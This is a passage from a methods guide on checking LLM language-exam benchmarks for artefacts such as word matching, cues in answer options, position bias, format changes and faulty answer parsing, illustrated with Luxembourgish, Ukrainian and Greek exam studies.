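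| What BERT saw of the passage | Accuracy | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 68.8% | 100% |
| Sentences in random order | 66.8% | 93% |
| Content words only | 62.0% | 76% |
| Words in random order within each sentence | 59.7% | 67% |
| Only the sentences most like the question | 52.1% | 40% |
| All words in random order | 51.7% | 38% |
| Nothing | 41.0% | 0% |

Sugawara and colleagues compared each of BERT's scores with the 68.8% it got with the full passage. BERT kept 76% of that score when it saw only the sentences most like the question. But it got 41.0% without any passage, so those sentences provided only 40% of the improvement that came from having the full passage. Sentence order hardly affected its score, which suggests that few of the questions BERT could answer depended on how the text developed its argument.

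They also took 20 RACE questions that BERT had answered correctly and checked whether a person could still find a reason for the answer in the altered text. When all the words were shuffled, people could find one for 30% of the questions, while BERT still answered 75% correctly. BERT was probably using links between the options and the words of the passage that people don't notice.

If a model still answers an item correctly after the change, the item doesn't require what the change removed. A failure doesn't show that the item does require it, because another model might succeed or the strange input may have confused this one.

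Shuffling the words is a less informative test with current models. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), models given written solutions to competition maths problems with the words in random order still answered correctly in 62% to 90% of cases, compared with less than 3% when random words replaced the original ones. These solutions are not exam passages, and a shuffled solution may still contain the answer. Even so, a model that answers a reading item from shuffled text may have worked out what the sentences said, so its success doesn't prove that matching was enough. Showing the model only the best-matching sentence avoids this problem.

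### Rewording

Rewording removes shared words without damaging the text. Most recent studies reword only the question. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini write five new versions of each of 52,935 questions, including 11,938 from RACE, and tested 34 models on them. Scores fell significantly, but the models' ranking stayed fairly stable. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, also found that scores fell when he reworded science questions and kept the options unchanged.

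A drop in accuracy after rewording doesn't prove that the original wording gave the answer away. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that models often failed the original question and then answered a reworded version correctly, and *perturber* (2026), a tool for rewording test questions, comes with a warning that paraphrasing can improve accuracy. An evaluator should therefore count changes in both directions. Suppose that, in a section of 26 items, six answers go from right to wrong after rewording and one goes from wrong to right. If rewording made no overall difference to accuracy, a split at least this uneven among seven changes would happen about 13% of the time. For eight against one, the figure is about 4%.

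Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, replaced each correct answer to school science questions with the paraphrase that the model found most likely. Accuracy rose by about 8% for their smallest model and 14% for two larger ones. Doing the same to the distractors lowered accuracy by 12% to 13%. These are extreme cases, because they chose the most favourable wording each time. They also compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, so the effect may be smaller for a model that replies with a letter. The questions had no passages, so the wording of an option can change a score even when there is no text to match it with.

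For a reading exam, the most direct test is to reword the sentence that shares words with the correct answer, leave the rest of the passage unchanged and run the item again. As a control, the evaluator rewords another sentence of similar length. If scores fall only after the first change, the models were relying on the shared words. Someone who knows the language well has to check that the new sentence has the same meaning as the old one and is no harder.

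Translation can also reduce word overlap. When da Silva and Eicher changed only the language of the passage, performance fell most on questions about explicitly stated or reorganised information and less on questions that required the deepest understanding. This may be partly because a passage in another language shares few words with an English question. An evaluator could translate the options of a Luxembourgish exam into English to reduce this overlap, although names and numbers would still match.

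New items can avoid the problem. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes NoLiMa, a test whose 58 pairs of questions and key sentences share almost no words. One sentence says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks who has been to Dresden. The solver has to know where the opera house is, so this design replaces word matching with general knowledge, which is a problem in a language exam. Paraphrases with everyday words are safer. For Luxembourgish, *LuxDiagRC* (Gonçalves, Lamsiyah and Schommer, 2026) describes 640 multiple-choice questions on 16 texts, with labels for the kind of reading each question requires and the type of each distractor. An evaluator could use the labels to check whether a model's errors cluster on distractors that borrow from the text.

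### When matching is a proper part of reading

People match words when they look for a departure time in a timetable, and finding stated information is one of the skills that reading exams are supposed to test. Apart from its faulty item, the item set on the play notice in TELEIA is a fair test of this skill. Learners also match words in exams, and the trial results used to set an exam's difficulty include the marks they gain that way.

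Some copied wording is hard to avoid at A1 and A2, where learners read short notices and messages. It becomes an artefact when the specification requires inference or following an argument, as it usually does at C1 and C2. Copied wording is also a problem at any level if the results are used to claim that a model knows Luxembourgish vocabulary, since someone who has never seen the language can match identical strings of letters.

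## Checking the answer options for cues

Word matching needs a passage, but some items give the key away through the options themselves, or through the way the options fit the stem. Guides for item writers list these cues. The table shows four of them in invented items:

| Cue | Stem | Options | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest option | What does "reluctant" mean in line 4? | A: tired; B: not willing to do something, or slow to agree to it; C: angry; D: proud | B |
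| Odd one out | Tom put the ___ in the oven. | A: coat; B: scarf; C: pie; D: shirt | C |
| Mismatch with the stem | In the text, Ana's brother works as an ___. | A: driver; B: nurse; C: engineer; D: teacher | C |
| Two options that cannot both be wrong | What does the notice tell visitors about Mondays? | A: The museum is open; B: The museum is closed; C: Tickets cost half price; D: The café serves lunch | B |

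Item writers often make the key (the correct option) longer than the other options because they want it to be beyond dispute, so test takers can sometimes guess it from its length. If a question asks what is in the oven and the options are a pie and three items of clothing, a test taker who doesn't know the word "oven" can still pick the pie. If the question stem ends in "an" and only "engineer" can follow it, a learner who knows that rule can answer a reading question without reading the text. If option A says a museum is open on Mondays and option B says it is closed, one of them must be true. Because the item has only one key, C and D can be ruled out, and a guesser's chance rises from 25% to 50%.

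A mismatch between an answer option and the stem is a fault only if the item is meant to test something else. In a grammar item, the task is to find the form that fits the sentence.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check 12 well-known English question sets against 19 item-writing rules from education research, such as putting numbers in order and avoiding "none of the above". Educators consider an item unacceptable if it breaks two or more rules, and in seven of the 12 sets, more than 90% of items appeared to do so. Sets taken from student exams had far fewer faults than those written by crowdworkers or programs. This is a good sign for language exams, though none of the 12 sets was a language exam.

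The ten models that took these tests scored 75% on items that broke at least two rules and 83% on the others, so bad writing seems to lower scores more often than it raises them. Removing the faulty items moved some models by two places in the ranking. The rule checks are rough, since the best single model agreed with a human judge on 82% of them, and never reporting a fault would have given 74% agreement.

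### Showing a model only the options

Always picking the longest option is the check that takes the least compute, but it can miss many cues. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, used 11,990 four-option items from a Ukrainian exam for candidate judges. Picking the longest option scored 27.8%, picking the one with the most words 30.1%, and always answering A 28.9%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 38.3% when it saw the options without the question.

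That is the options-only test, and it works like this on a language exam:

1. Remove the stem and the passage, keep the options, and ask the model which one is most likely to be correct.
2. Ask eight times in separate prompts, with the options in a new random order each time.
3. Flag an item if the model picks the key at least five times. A blind guesser does that on 2.7% of four-option items.
4. Work out how much of the score comes from a preference for certain positions, and subtract it.
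5. For reading items, run the question and options without the passage as well. A cue that depends on the stem, such as "an" before "engineer", shows up only in this run.

Step 4 matters when the options appear in a single fixed order. If q is the share of replies that name a position and k is the share of keys at that position, a model that ignores what the options say scores

q_A × k_A + q_B × k_B + q_C × k_C + q_D × k_D

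Llama 3.1 8B answered A on 92% of a large subset of the Ukrainian items, and A was the correct answer on 29% of them. It scored 29.2%, only 0.5 points more than the 28.7% expected from guessing with the same preference for A. GPT-5.6 spread its answers evenly across the options and scored 51.5% on the same items, compared with the 25.0% expected from guessing evenly.

The evaluator can also avoid the subtraction by testing the model with the key in each position. If the model ignores the content, its four scores are the rates at which it picks each position, so they average 25% however strongly it prefers one position. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 12.2% with the key at A and 65.0% with the key at D, so it strongly preferred the last position. Its average over the four positions was 35.7%, above the 25% expected from position alone, so it also used information in the options.

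The cues were in a minority of the items. Haiku picked the key all eight times on 1,419 items (11.8%), against 0.2 expected by chance, and never picked it on 3,517. Ovcharov cites an item on what a child under 14 may do alone. The key contains "minor everyday transactions", and one distractor contains "various everyday transactions", a phrase lawyers don't use. He concludes that models recognise what sounds like real law. Simple copying doesn't explain this result, because a program that searched 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation for the options' wording scored only 12.8%.

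One cue in a language exam is a distractor that no native speaker would say. Spotting it is fair in a vocabulary item, because knowing which phrases exist is part of knowing the language, but in a reading item it doesn't show whether the model understood the passage.

### What success without the question means

Researchers disagree about how serious a problem a high options-only score is. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Balepur and others in which models that saw only the options beat a simple baseline in 11 of 12 settings. It is still unclear whether models also rely on cues in the options when they can see the question.

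Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built a test to find out. They took 7,611 questions from six sets about everyday knowledge and science and linked two questions whenever the key of each closely resembled a distractor of the other. Each pair then became two items with the same two options and opposite answers. A language exam could do the same with "since" and "for":

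- She has lived in Lisbon ___ 2019.
- She has lived in Lisbon ___ six years.

A model that uses only the options will choose the same word both times and get exactly one of the two items right. The finished contrast set had 820 questions. Three doctoral students compared 50 of them with randomly paired questions and found the distractors in the contrast set more plausible.

Twelve models answered the original questions and the contrast set, with the question and options shown each time. The models' rankings on the two sets agreed closely, with a Kendall's tau of 0.88 or 0.91, depending on the number of worked examples in the prompt. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs ranked in the same order on both sets minus the share ranked in opposite orders, so about 62 or 63 of the 66 pairs kept their order. Balepur and Rudinger concluded that no model's rank was due to cues in the options.

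That is good evidence about how the models rank, but the ranking would be the same if cues had raised every model's score by ten points. The models were also early ones, such as Llama 2, and Ovcharov found that the strongest models now gain the most from the answer options.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, studied how models succeed without seeing the question. They tested 12 models on 1,000 items each from a school science test (ARC), MMLU and a set of graduate-level questions, both in full and with only the answer options. With only the options, every model beat chance, and GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC. Step-by-step reasoning significantly raised scores on the full items in 25 of 36 combinations of model and test, but raised options-only scores significantly in 15.

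Balepur and colleagues then read 180 of the reasoning texts. Some models used superficial cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones, noticed what several had in common or tried to guess the missing question. On the science test, the guessed question matched the real one in meaning in 83% of the successful cases and 9% of the failures. They argue that this is a skill rather than a trick, so a high options-only score doesn't prove that an item is faulty.

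Two things weaken the argument. A model's written reasoning may not show how it chose its answer, although the reasoning here passed several consistency checks. A model could also reconstruct a question because it saw the item in training. No guess repeated the original wording exactly, but Balepur and colleagues could not rule out this explanation.

*BenchMarker* has three strong models answer each item from the options alone and guess the question. It reports a shortcut only if they find the key and their question differs from the real one. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, this rule cut the share of suspect items from 83% to 6%. The tool also found 47% of TruthfulQA online, so the models may have answered some of the cleared items from memory. Across all 12 test sets, removing the remaining shortcut items did not change the ranking of the ten models.

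The rule is too generous for reading items. In a science test, a model that infers the question and answers it has used the knowledge that the item tests. In a reading item, the passage is missing as well as the question. A model may well guess from the options in the Mill Street Pool item, two girls and a man, that the question is about free entry, but it needs the notice to know who gets in free. A correct answer from the options alone therefore counts against a reading item, whether or not the model guessed the question.

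### Repairing items that contain a cue

The odd-one-out cue is easy to fix once someone spots it. One science item asked what best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat, with a car engine as the key and a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as distractors. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the key without seeing the question because the engine was the only option that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle.

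Deleting every item that fails is less reliable. Ovcharov removed the items that Haiku had guessed correctly at least five times out of eight, which left 8,128. Without the question, Haiku then scored 20.4% on them, below chance, but GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5%. In November 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%. The models may have memorised the items, which had been online since July 2024. To test this, Ovcharov hid one distractor and asked the models to reproduce it. Gemini reproduced it almost word for word in 8.6% of cases, but it was no better at guessing the key on those items than on others. A filter should therefore use several strong models from different companies, and even then later models may still be able to guess the remaining items.

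Rewriting distractors can also introduce cues. Ovcharov replaced distractors with the correct answers to other questions, so that every option stated real law. Sonnet's score without the question fell from 38.6% to 16.8%. As with word matching, a score that far below chance shows that the options contain a cue. When Sonnet wrote new distractors, it scored 38.1% without the question, against 27.4% with the human-written ones. With 113 items that difference could be chance, but evaluators can easily avoid the risk by not using a model to write distractors if its family will later take the test.

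*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* suggests pooling the options of several questions about one text into a single list and having the model choose one option for each question. Language exams already do this in matching tasks. Pooling the options should weaken the odd-one-out cue, because a distractor that looks out of place in its own item may be a sensible answer to another. The longer list also lowers the score expected from guessing.

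### The order of the options

A preference for certain positions can also change the score when the model sees the whole item. To measure it, the evaluator runs each item once per option and moves every option along one place each time:

| Run | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | since | for | ago | from |
| 2 | from | since | for | ago |
| 3 | ago | from | since | for |
| 4 | for | ago | from | since |

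Rotating the options over four runs puts the key, "since", and each distractor in every position once. The score to report is the average over the four runs, and the difference in score between the best and worst key positions shows how much the order matters. Running the same 26 items four times barely reduces the margin of error. Options such as "none of the above" have to stay last.

Moving the correct answer can change a model's score substantially. In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) moved the correct answers in MMLU to the positions that Claude 3 Haiku chose least often, and the model's accuracy fell from 67.0% to 53.3%. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 on hard science questions. Moving the correct answer or reordering the letters usually changed scores by more than 5 points, while repeating an identical run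 changed them by at most 0.7 points. Most models did best with the correct answer at A, which is where some public evaluation programs put it by default.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, fixed the key at each position in turn and tested newer models on MMLU and its translations. The table shows the gap in points between the best and worst position when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning:

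| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 20.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.4 | 11.5 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Every gap is larger outside English, which matters for testing small languages. In English, Qwen3-1.7B had a gap of 15.3 points when it answered directly and 56.9 when the prompt also contained five worked examples. Li and colleagues found almost no effect on models that reason at length before answering. In the Luxembourgish study, however, the models wrote only the chosen option, and Lothritz and Cabot do not mention shuffling the options.

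Even a wide gap in accuracy between key positions may change a section's total only a little. Suppose a model gets 65% right with the key at A, 75% at B or C and 85% at D. With ten keys at A, 12 at B or C and four at D, it can expect 18.9 of 26. With the counts at A and D swapped, it can expect 20.1. That is a difference of about one item, so the order is a serious problem mainly when most keys share a position or when the evaluator is comparing models with similar scores. Keys tend to cluster in certain positions when a model writes the items. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that nearly all the models it tested put the key at D too rarely, so evaluators should shuffle the options of model-written items.

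#### A preference for a place or for a letter

In an ordinary list, the first option is always labelled A. To separate the effects of position and letter, Zhu and colleagues kept the key in first place and changed its letter, for example by labelling the options B, A, C, D. In other runs they kept the letters in order and moved the key. If the score changes when only the letter changes, the model is biased toward certain letters.

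Ovcharov changed the option labels instead. Sonnet picked the first option 9.2% of the time with Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with numbers, so its bias against the first position did not come from the letter A. It favoured the last option, picking it between 31.0% and 47.7% of the time depending on the labels. Zheng and others, whom Ovcharov cites, had earlier traced most of the effect to the letters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes the direction of the bias as disputed and its size as well established.

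Leaving out the option letters, as in the Luxembourgish prompt, removes any preference for particular letters, but not for particular positions. When Jeong and colleagues did this with Claude 3 Haiku, its accuracy went from 67.6% to 67.1%. Shuffling the options alone gave 64.6%, and doing both gave 23.8%, about chance level. Since each change alone lowered accuracy by at most 3 points, a scoring error seems more likely than Jeong and colleagues' interpretation, that the model had relied on shortcuts.

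#### What corrections do

Some corrections change the model's answers after the run. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, compared them in October 2026 on 41 models and 12 benchmarks. They start from the rotation design and measure two things. The flip rate is the share of items on which the model chooses a different option, by content, when the order changes. The positional skew is how unevenly the answers to those items fall on the four positions. An item without a flip lands once on each position, so it can't make the totals uneven. The unevenness of all answers, as a standard deviation, is therefore exactly

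flip rate × positional skew

Suppose model X flips on 20% of items when the options are reordered, and answers A in 55% of its runs on those items. Model Y flips on 60% and answers A in 35% of its runs on them. On the remaining items, both models choose each of the four letters equally often. X then answers A in 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 55% = 31% of all runs, and Y in 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 35% = 31%. Their letter counts match, although the order affects three times as many of Y's answers. Neither the letter count nor the flip rate requires the answer key.

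One correction, PriDe, estimates from a few items how much a model favours each letter and divides that preference out of its probabilities. Another asks each question in one order and in reverse, multiplies the two probabilities of each option and picks the largest product. These are their average results on items with at least three options:

| Correction | Gap between key positions, in points | Model pairs that swap rank when the order changes | Change in accuracy, in points | Change in items always answered wrongly, in points |
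|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Reversal | 8.2 | 10.6% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal | 5.3 | 10.6% | +2.9 | +6.6 |

The two corrections narrow the gap by similar amounts, but only reversal makes the answers more stable, partly because some answers settle on a wrong option. Ok and colleagues therefore advise reporting accuracy with both measures. Reversal cancels a steady drift in preference from A to D, but not a preference for the outer options over the inner ones, because A and D only swap places with each other.

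Both methods need the probability of each letter, which many hosted models don't provide. According to *GYROval*, the only remedy is then to change the order of the options. Reordering deals only with position, not with a key that stands out by its content.

### Grammar items with nearly identical options

One Luxembourgish item asks for the missing word in a sentence about skating on frozen ponds:

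> Op ___ Weiere kann een de Wanter Schlittschong fueren.

The options are *zougefruer*, *zougefruerene*, *zougefruerenen* and *zougefréieren*, all forms of the verb for "freeze over". None is much longer than the rest or belongs to a different topic, and general knowledge doesn't help. The two middle options differ only in a final *n*, which Luxembourgish drops before most consonants, including the *w* of *Weiere*. A test taker has to know the adjective ending and that rule to choose *zougefruerene*.

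Lothritz and Cabot think that near-identical options are why adjectives, past tense and cases were the hardest grammar topics for the large models. The five strongest models together got 58% of the adjective items and 64% of the case items right, compared with 88% of the vocabulary items on nouns. But they also got 91% of the present-tense items right, and those options are probably forms of a single verb too, so some of the difficulty of the harder topics must come from the grammar rules themselves.

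Ovcharov's results support the idea that options give few cues to the answer when they only point to numbered statements in the stem, such as "i and iii". He repeated his test on 1,655 Swiss law questions with options of this kind. GPT-5.6 scored 22.8% without the question, slightly below chance, and 80.8% with it.

Near-identical options can still contain a cue if the writer made the distractors by altering the key, because the key then tends to resemble all of them. Turning the key *zougefruerene* into each of the other three options takes seven single-letter changes in total, compared with nine for *zougefruerenen* and eleven for each of the other two. A program that always picks the option closest to the others would therefore get this item right without knowing any Luxembourgish. Running it on all 165 grammar items would show whether that was luck, and running it on the C2 grammar items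 could help show whether such a cue explains DeepSeek-R1's perfect score.

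## Checking what changed when the exam became a benchmark

In the Luxembourgish study, a native speaker among the researchers wrote options for the open gap-fill items so that one prompt would work for the whole exam. Most exam benchmarks involve changes of this kind:

| Change | Likely effect on the score | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Open gap-fill becomes multiple choice | Higher | Run the same items in both forms |
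| Audio becomes a transcript | Higher | Play the recordings to a model that accepts audio |
| Speaking and writing drop out | Higher, if the model reads better than it writes | Have examiners mark the model's answers to the writing tasks |
| A matching task becomes separate items | Slightly lower with the full list of options, higher with a short one | Run the whole task in one prompt |
| One prompt serves every item type | Lower, by different amounts for different models | Write an instruction for each type |
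| A program finds the answer by matching text | Lower, by different amounts for different models | Read a sample of replies by hand |

### One gap-fill item in two forms

Lothritz and Cabot print one item in the form that the models saw:

> Den Direkter ass houfereg ___ eis Leeschtung.

The sentence says that the director is proud of our performance. The options are *iwwert* (about), *fir* (for), *mat* (with) and *op* (on), and the right word is *op*. The table compares this version with an open one that offers no options:

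| Step | Open item | With four options |
|---|---|---|
| See what kind of word is missing | The learner works it out | The options show that it is a preposition |
| Think of possible words | The learner recalls them | The list contains them |
| Pick the one that goes with *houfereg* | The learner has to know it | The learner has to know it, or guesses with a 25% chance |
| Spell it | The learner writes it | The learner copies it |

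An English speaker might write *vun* ("of") in the open item and lose the mark. In the multiple-choice item, *vun* isn't an option, so the same learner gets a second chance. A Dutch speaker, whose language also uses *op* after "proud", only has to recognise the word.

Suppose a model can produce the right word for 40 of 100 open items. For another 30 it can only recognise the right word among four options, and for the last 30 it can do neither and guesses at random. It scores 40% when the items are open and, on average, 77.5% when they are multiple-choice. Correcting for guessing lowers the second score only to 70%, because the correction removes the lucky guesses but not the items where the model recognised the right word.

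Maths problems allow a direct comparison of questions with and without options, because a program can check a free answer exactly. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave a small Qwen model the same hard problems in both formats. It got about 52% right without options and significantly more with them. Agreement between the two sets of results, measured by Scott's π, was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In 85% of the cases where the results differed, the model was right only when it had the options.

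The size of the effect in a language exam depends on the distractors, and it is probably smallest when the options are nearly identical, as in the item about skating on frozen ponds. A benchmark should therefore mark the items that had no options in the original, so that readers can compare them with the rest.

There is still a good reason to convert open gaps to multiple choice, because an open gap needs a list of every acceptable word, which is hard to write. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes English items for American schools. An automated reviewer scored 43,227 of these items. At least 98% of the multiple-choice items by the two strongest models passed, while the pass rate for gap-fill items ranged from 82.8% to 96.7% across five models. Rules that kept wrong words off the answer list made the models leave out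 valid ones, and rules that kept valid words on the list let in wrong ones. Three other reviewing models agreed only weakly with the first about which items should pass, but all of them rated the gap-fill items lower.

### Closed and open questions in Greek

*Pass or Fail?* shows how far scores can differ between formats within one subject. It tested four models on entrance exams for selective Greek schools and on the national university entrance exams. Closed questions ask for the letter or number of an option. Short-answer questions ask for a word, a phrase or a set of matches, and a program compares the reply with the key after removing formatting and explanations. Open questions ask for a full answer, which Google's Gemma 3 27B grades from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. These are the scores for Greek language in the school exams, in per cent:

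| Model | Closed (735 items) | Short answer (57 items) | Open (61 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KriKri 8B | 56.5 | 21.7 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1 | 7.1 | 56.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 75.9 | 35.3 | 75.9 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 68.3 | 30.4 | 74.8 |

KriKri is Llama 3.1 8B with extra training on Greek. It scores 19 points below Gemma 4 on closed questions, but the two are level on open questions. A developer picking a Greek model would choose differently depending on which type of question they looked at.

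The short-answer questions come closest to an open gap-fill, and all four models did worst on them. Gemma 4 scored less than half as much as on closed questions. The lack of answer options probably explains part of that drop, but the questions and the marking also differ between the columns. The margin of error on 57 items is about 12 points either way.

Partial credit raises scores on the open items. One question asked for a synonym of "change" in a notice about opening hours. Llama answered with a verb that means moving to another place, and the grader gave it half a mark. The same answer to a closed item would have earned nothing.

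The order is reversed in the university entrance exams, where the four models scored 83% to 97% on 30 closed questions about Greek language and 57% to 82% on 42 open ones. Comparing the closed and open parts of an exam therefore can't show how the answer options affect scores, which requires running the same item in both forms.

### Listening, writing and matching tasks

In a listening test, the learner hears a recording once or twice at the speaker's pace and has to pick out the words. In a transcript, the words are already separated and spelled, and a model can reread them, so the task becomes reading informal language. A transcript also loses the speaker's tone, which can make irony harder to detect, but using one should raise the score on most items. Across all 45 models, Lothritz and Cabot found no significant difference between reading scores and transcript scores, as one would expect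 if both sections test reading.

Developers usually drop the writing section because it has no answer key. *Pass or Fail?* leaves out the essays for this reason. If a model reads a language better than it writes it, as is likely for a small language, its score on the remaining sections overstates its general command of the language.

The Luxembourgish study allows a partial check, because the models also wrote headlines for 300 news articles and short descriptions for 300 Wikipedia articles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded the texts. Among the eight largest models, exam scores correlated with grammar and spelling at 0.78 for descriptions and 0.09 for headlines. With only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.96 for descriptions and from −0.65 to 0.75 for headlines. The exam score is therefore weak evidence about which of the large models writes the best Luxembourgish.

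Splitting a matching task usually has a smaller effect. In the Cambridge task with five gaps and eight sentences, a candidate who is sure of three gaps chooses the other two from the five sentences left, for an expected score of 3.4 out of 5. If each gap becomes a separate prompt listing all eight sentences, a model with the same knowledge can't rule out the sentences it has already used, and its expected score is 3.25. If each prompt listed only four options, it would be 3.5. The loss is larger in tasks without spare sentences. With five gaps and five sentences, the expected scores are 4.0 for the candidate and 3.4 for the model.

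The evaluator also has to decide what to put in the other four gaps. Filling them with the correct sentences gives the model a more complete text than any candidate had. Running the whole task in one prompt avoids this, but then the marking program has to read a list of answers. If it compares answers by position, a model that skips the second gap also loses marks for later gaps it answered correctly.

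### Scores below chance

The Luxembourgish study uses a single prompt, in which the model must choose the option that best fills a blank from a list separated by commas. That instruction works for the item about the proud director, but not for a true/false statement, which has no blank. The commas also make an option such as "baking, Tuesdays at 10 am" look like two options.

Most of the small and large models coped with this prompt. The 15 models with between 15 and 200 billion parameters did not, as a comparison within two model families shows (scores in per cent over all six levels):

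| Model | Vocabulary | Grammar | Reading | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.9 | 34.5 | 50.3 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.5 | 14.5 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.5 | 43.6 | 62.6 | 53.5 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 34.2 | 32.7 | 45.2 | 38.7 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 12.3 | 7.3 | 2.6 | 5.2 |

Blind guessing would score about 25% on vocabulary and around 40% on reading and conversation. Five of the 15 models got none of the 155 reading items right, and none got more than four. (One score in the group looks normal, 33.0% for Llama 3.1 70B at B1, but its section scores at that level add up to only 14.6%. The 8B model also scored 33.0% at B1, so the figure is probably a copying error.)

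Llama 3.1 70B got three of the 152 true/false items right, where random guessing would get about 76. The most likely explanation by far is that the program couldn't match most of the model's replies to either option. A preference for one answer can't explain the score, because a model that always answers "true" gets every item right where "true" is the key. Tempting distractors can push a model below chance on a few items, as happened with the mosquito item in the Spanish study. But to get 149 items wrong by choosing an answer each time, a model would have to know nearly all the right answers and give the opposite.

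The share of replies that the program could read has an upper limit. If *v* is that share and *a* is the accuracy on those replies, then

score = v × a

If the readable answers were at least as accurate as guesses, *a* is at least the chance floor, so *v* is at most the score divided by that floor. For Llama 3.1 70B, *v* is therefore at most 4% (2% / 50%) on true/false items and would be at most 58% (14.5% / 25%) on grammar items with four options.

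The writing tasks also make it unlikely that these 15 models simply don't know Luxembourgish. Many of them scored higher on the headlines and descriptions than models with high exam scores, although the grader had instructions to give 0 for grammar to anything not in Luxembourgish. Lothritz and Cabot conclude that exams are not an adequate method for models of this size. A fault in the prompt or the marking is a simpler explanation for the low exam scores, and it may also be why exam and writing scores have a correlation of only 0.27 to 0.39 across all 45 models.

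It is harder to tell which fault caused the low scores. Larger models may have added explanations to their answers, which the program would have rejected because it repaired only small typing errors. But the problem affects models from several developers and starts at the same model size for each. Mistral's 12-billion model scored 52.9% at A1, and its 22-billion model scored 4.8%. The shared threshold suggests that the researchers ran the larger models differently, for example with a limit on the length of the prompt or reply. Such a limit would also fit the especially low scores on items with long texts.

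#### How to test for a format problem

The evaluator needs the raw replies, and most of the checks take little time:

1. Count the replies that the program could read, and report this share next to the accuracy. *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark with images, does this and reports average shares of 99.33% for five commercial models and 95.07% for ten with downloadable weights.
2. Calculate accuracy on the readable replies alone. If it is well above chance, the model knows more than its score suggests. This figure may flatter the model, because it may answer more cleanly when the item is easy.
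3. Read about 50 rejected replies. If a person can see which option the model meant, the marking is at fault. If the replies are off the subject, the prompt is the likelier cause.
4. Run the answer key itself through the marking program, first as it stands and then with a full stop, in quotation marks and inside a sentence. Every version should score 100%.
5. Mark the saved replies again with a more tolerant method. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes one that searches for phrases such as "the answer is" and then has GPT-4o mini extract the letter.

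Developers also differ in how they score a reply that can't be parsed. *Intention Collapse* (2026) counts it as wrong and reports the share of well-formed replies. *ABCD* (2026) replaces it with a random option, so a model with a format problem scores near chance instead of near zero. Random replacement is fairer to the model but makes the format problem harder to notice.

A score at chance can have a different cause from one near zero. *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024) found six models that gave almost only unusable replies, which leads to a score near zero. Another ten almost always gave the same letter, and their answers spread evenly over the four letters once the options were in random order, which leads to a score near chance.

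#### How much string matching can cost

Even when the program finds an answer in the reply, it may fail to see that the answer is right. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured both errors with 36 models and 15 tests. They told the models to end with "Final answer:" and the answer, and compared a standard marking program with the verdicts of a large model that agreed with human graders 97.5% of the time. The table shows how many points the program added or took away:

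| Model | Multiple choice, total | Answer not found | Answer found but not matched | Questions on a passage, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −23.3 | −0.9 | −22.3 | −21.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −1.1 | −1.1 | −0.1 | −18.4 |
| Qwen 3 4B | −3.2 | −0.5 | −2.7 | −20.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | −25.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 | −28.7 |

The marking program lowered Qwen 3 32B by about 18 places in a ranking of 36 models on multiple-choice tests. The larger Qwen model lost far more than the smaller one, but in the Llama family the smaller model lost more, so model size doesn't predict the loss. Nearly all of the loss came from replies in which the program had found an answer, so a high share of readable replies doesn't prove that the marking is sound.

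The last column covers questions whose answer is a short phrase from a passage, much like short-answer reading items. Every model in the table lost at least 18 points there, often because a correct answer was longer than the one in the answer key.

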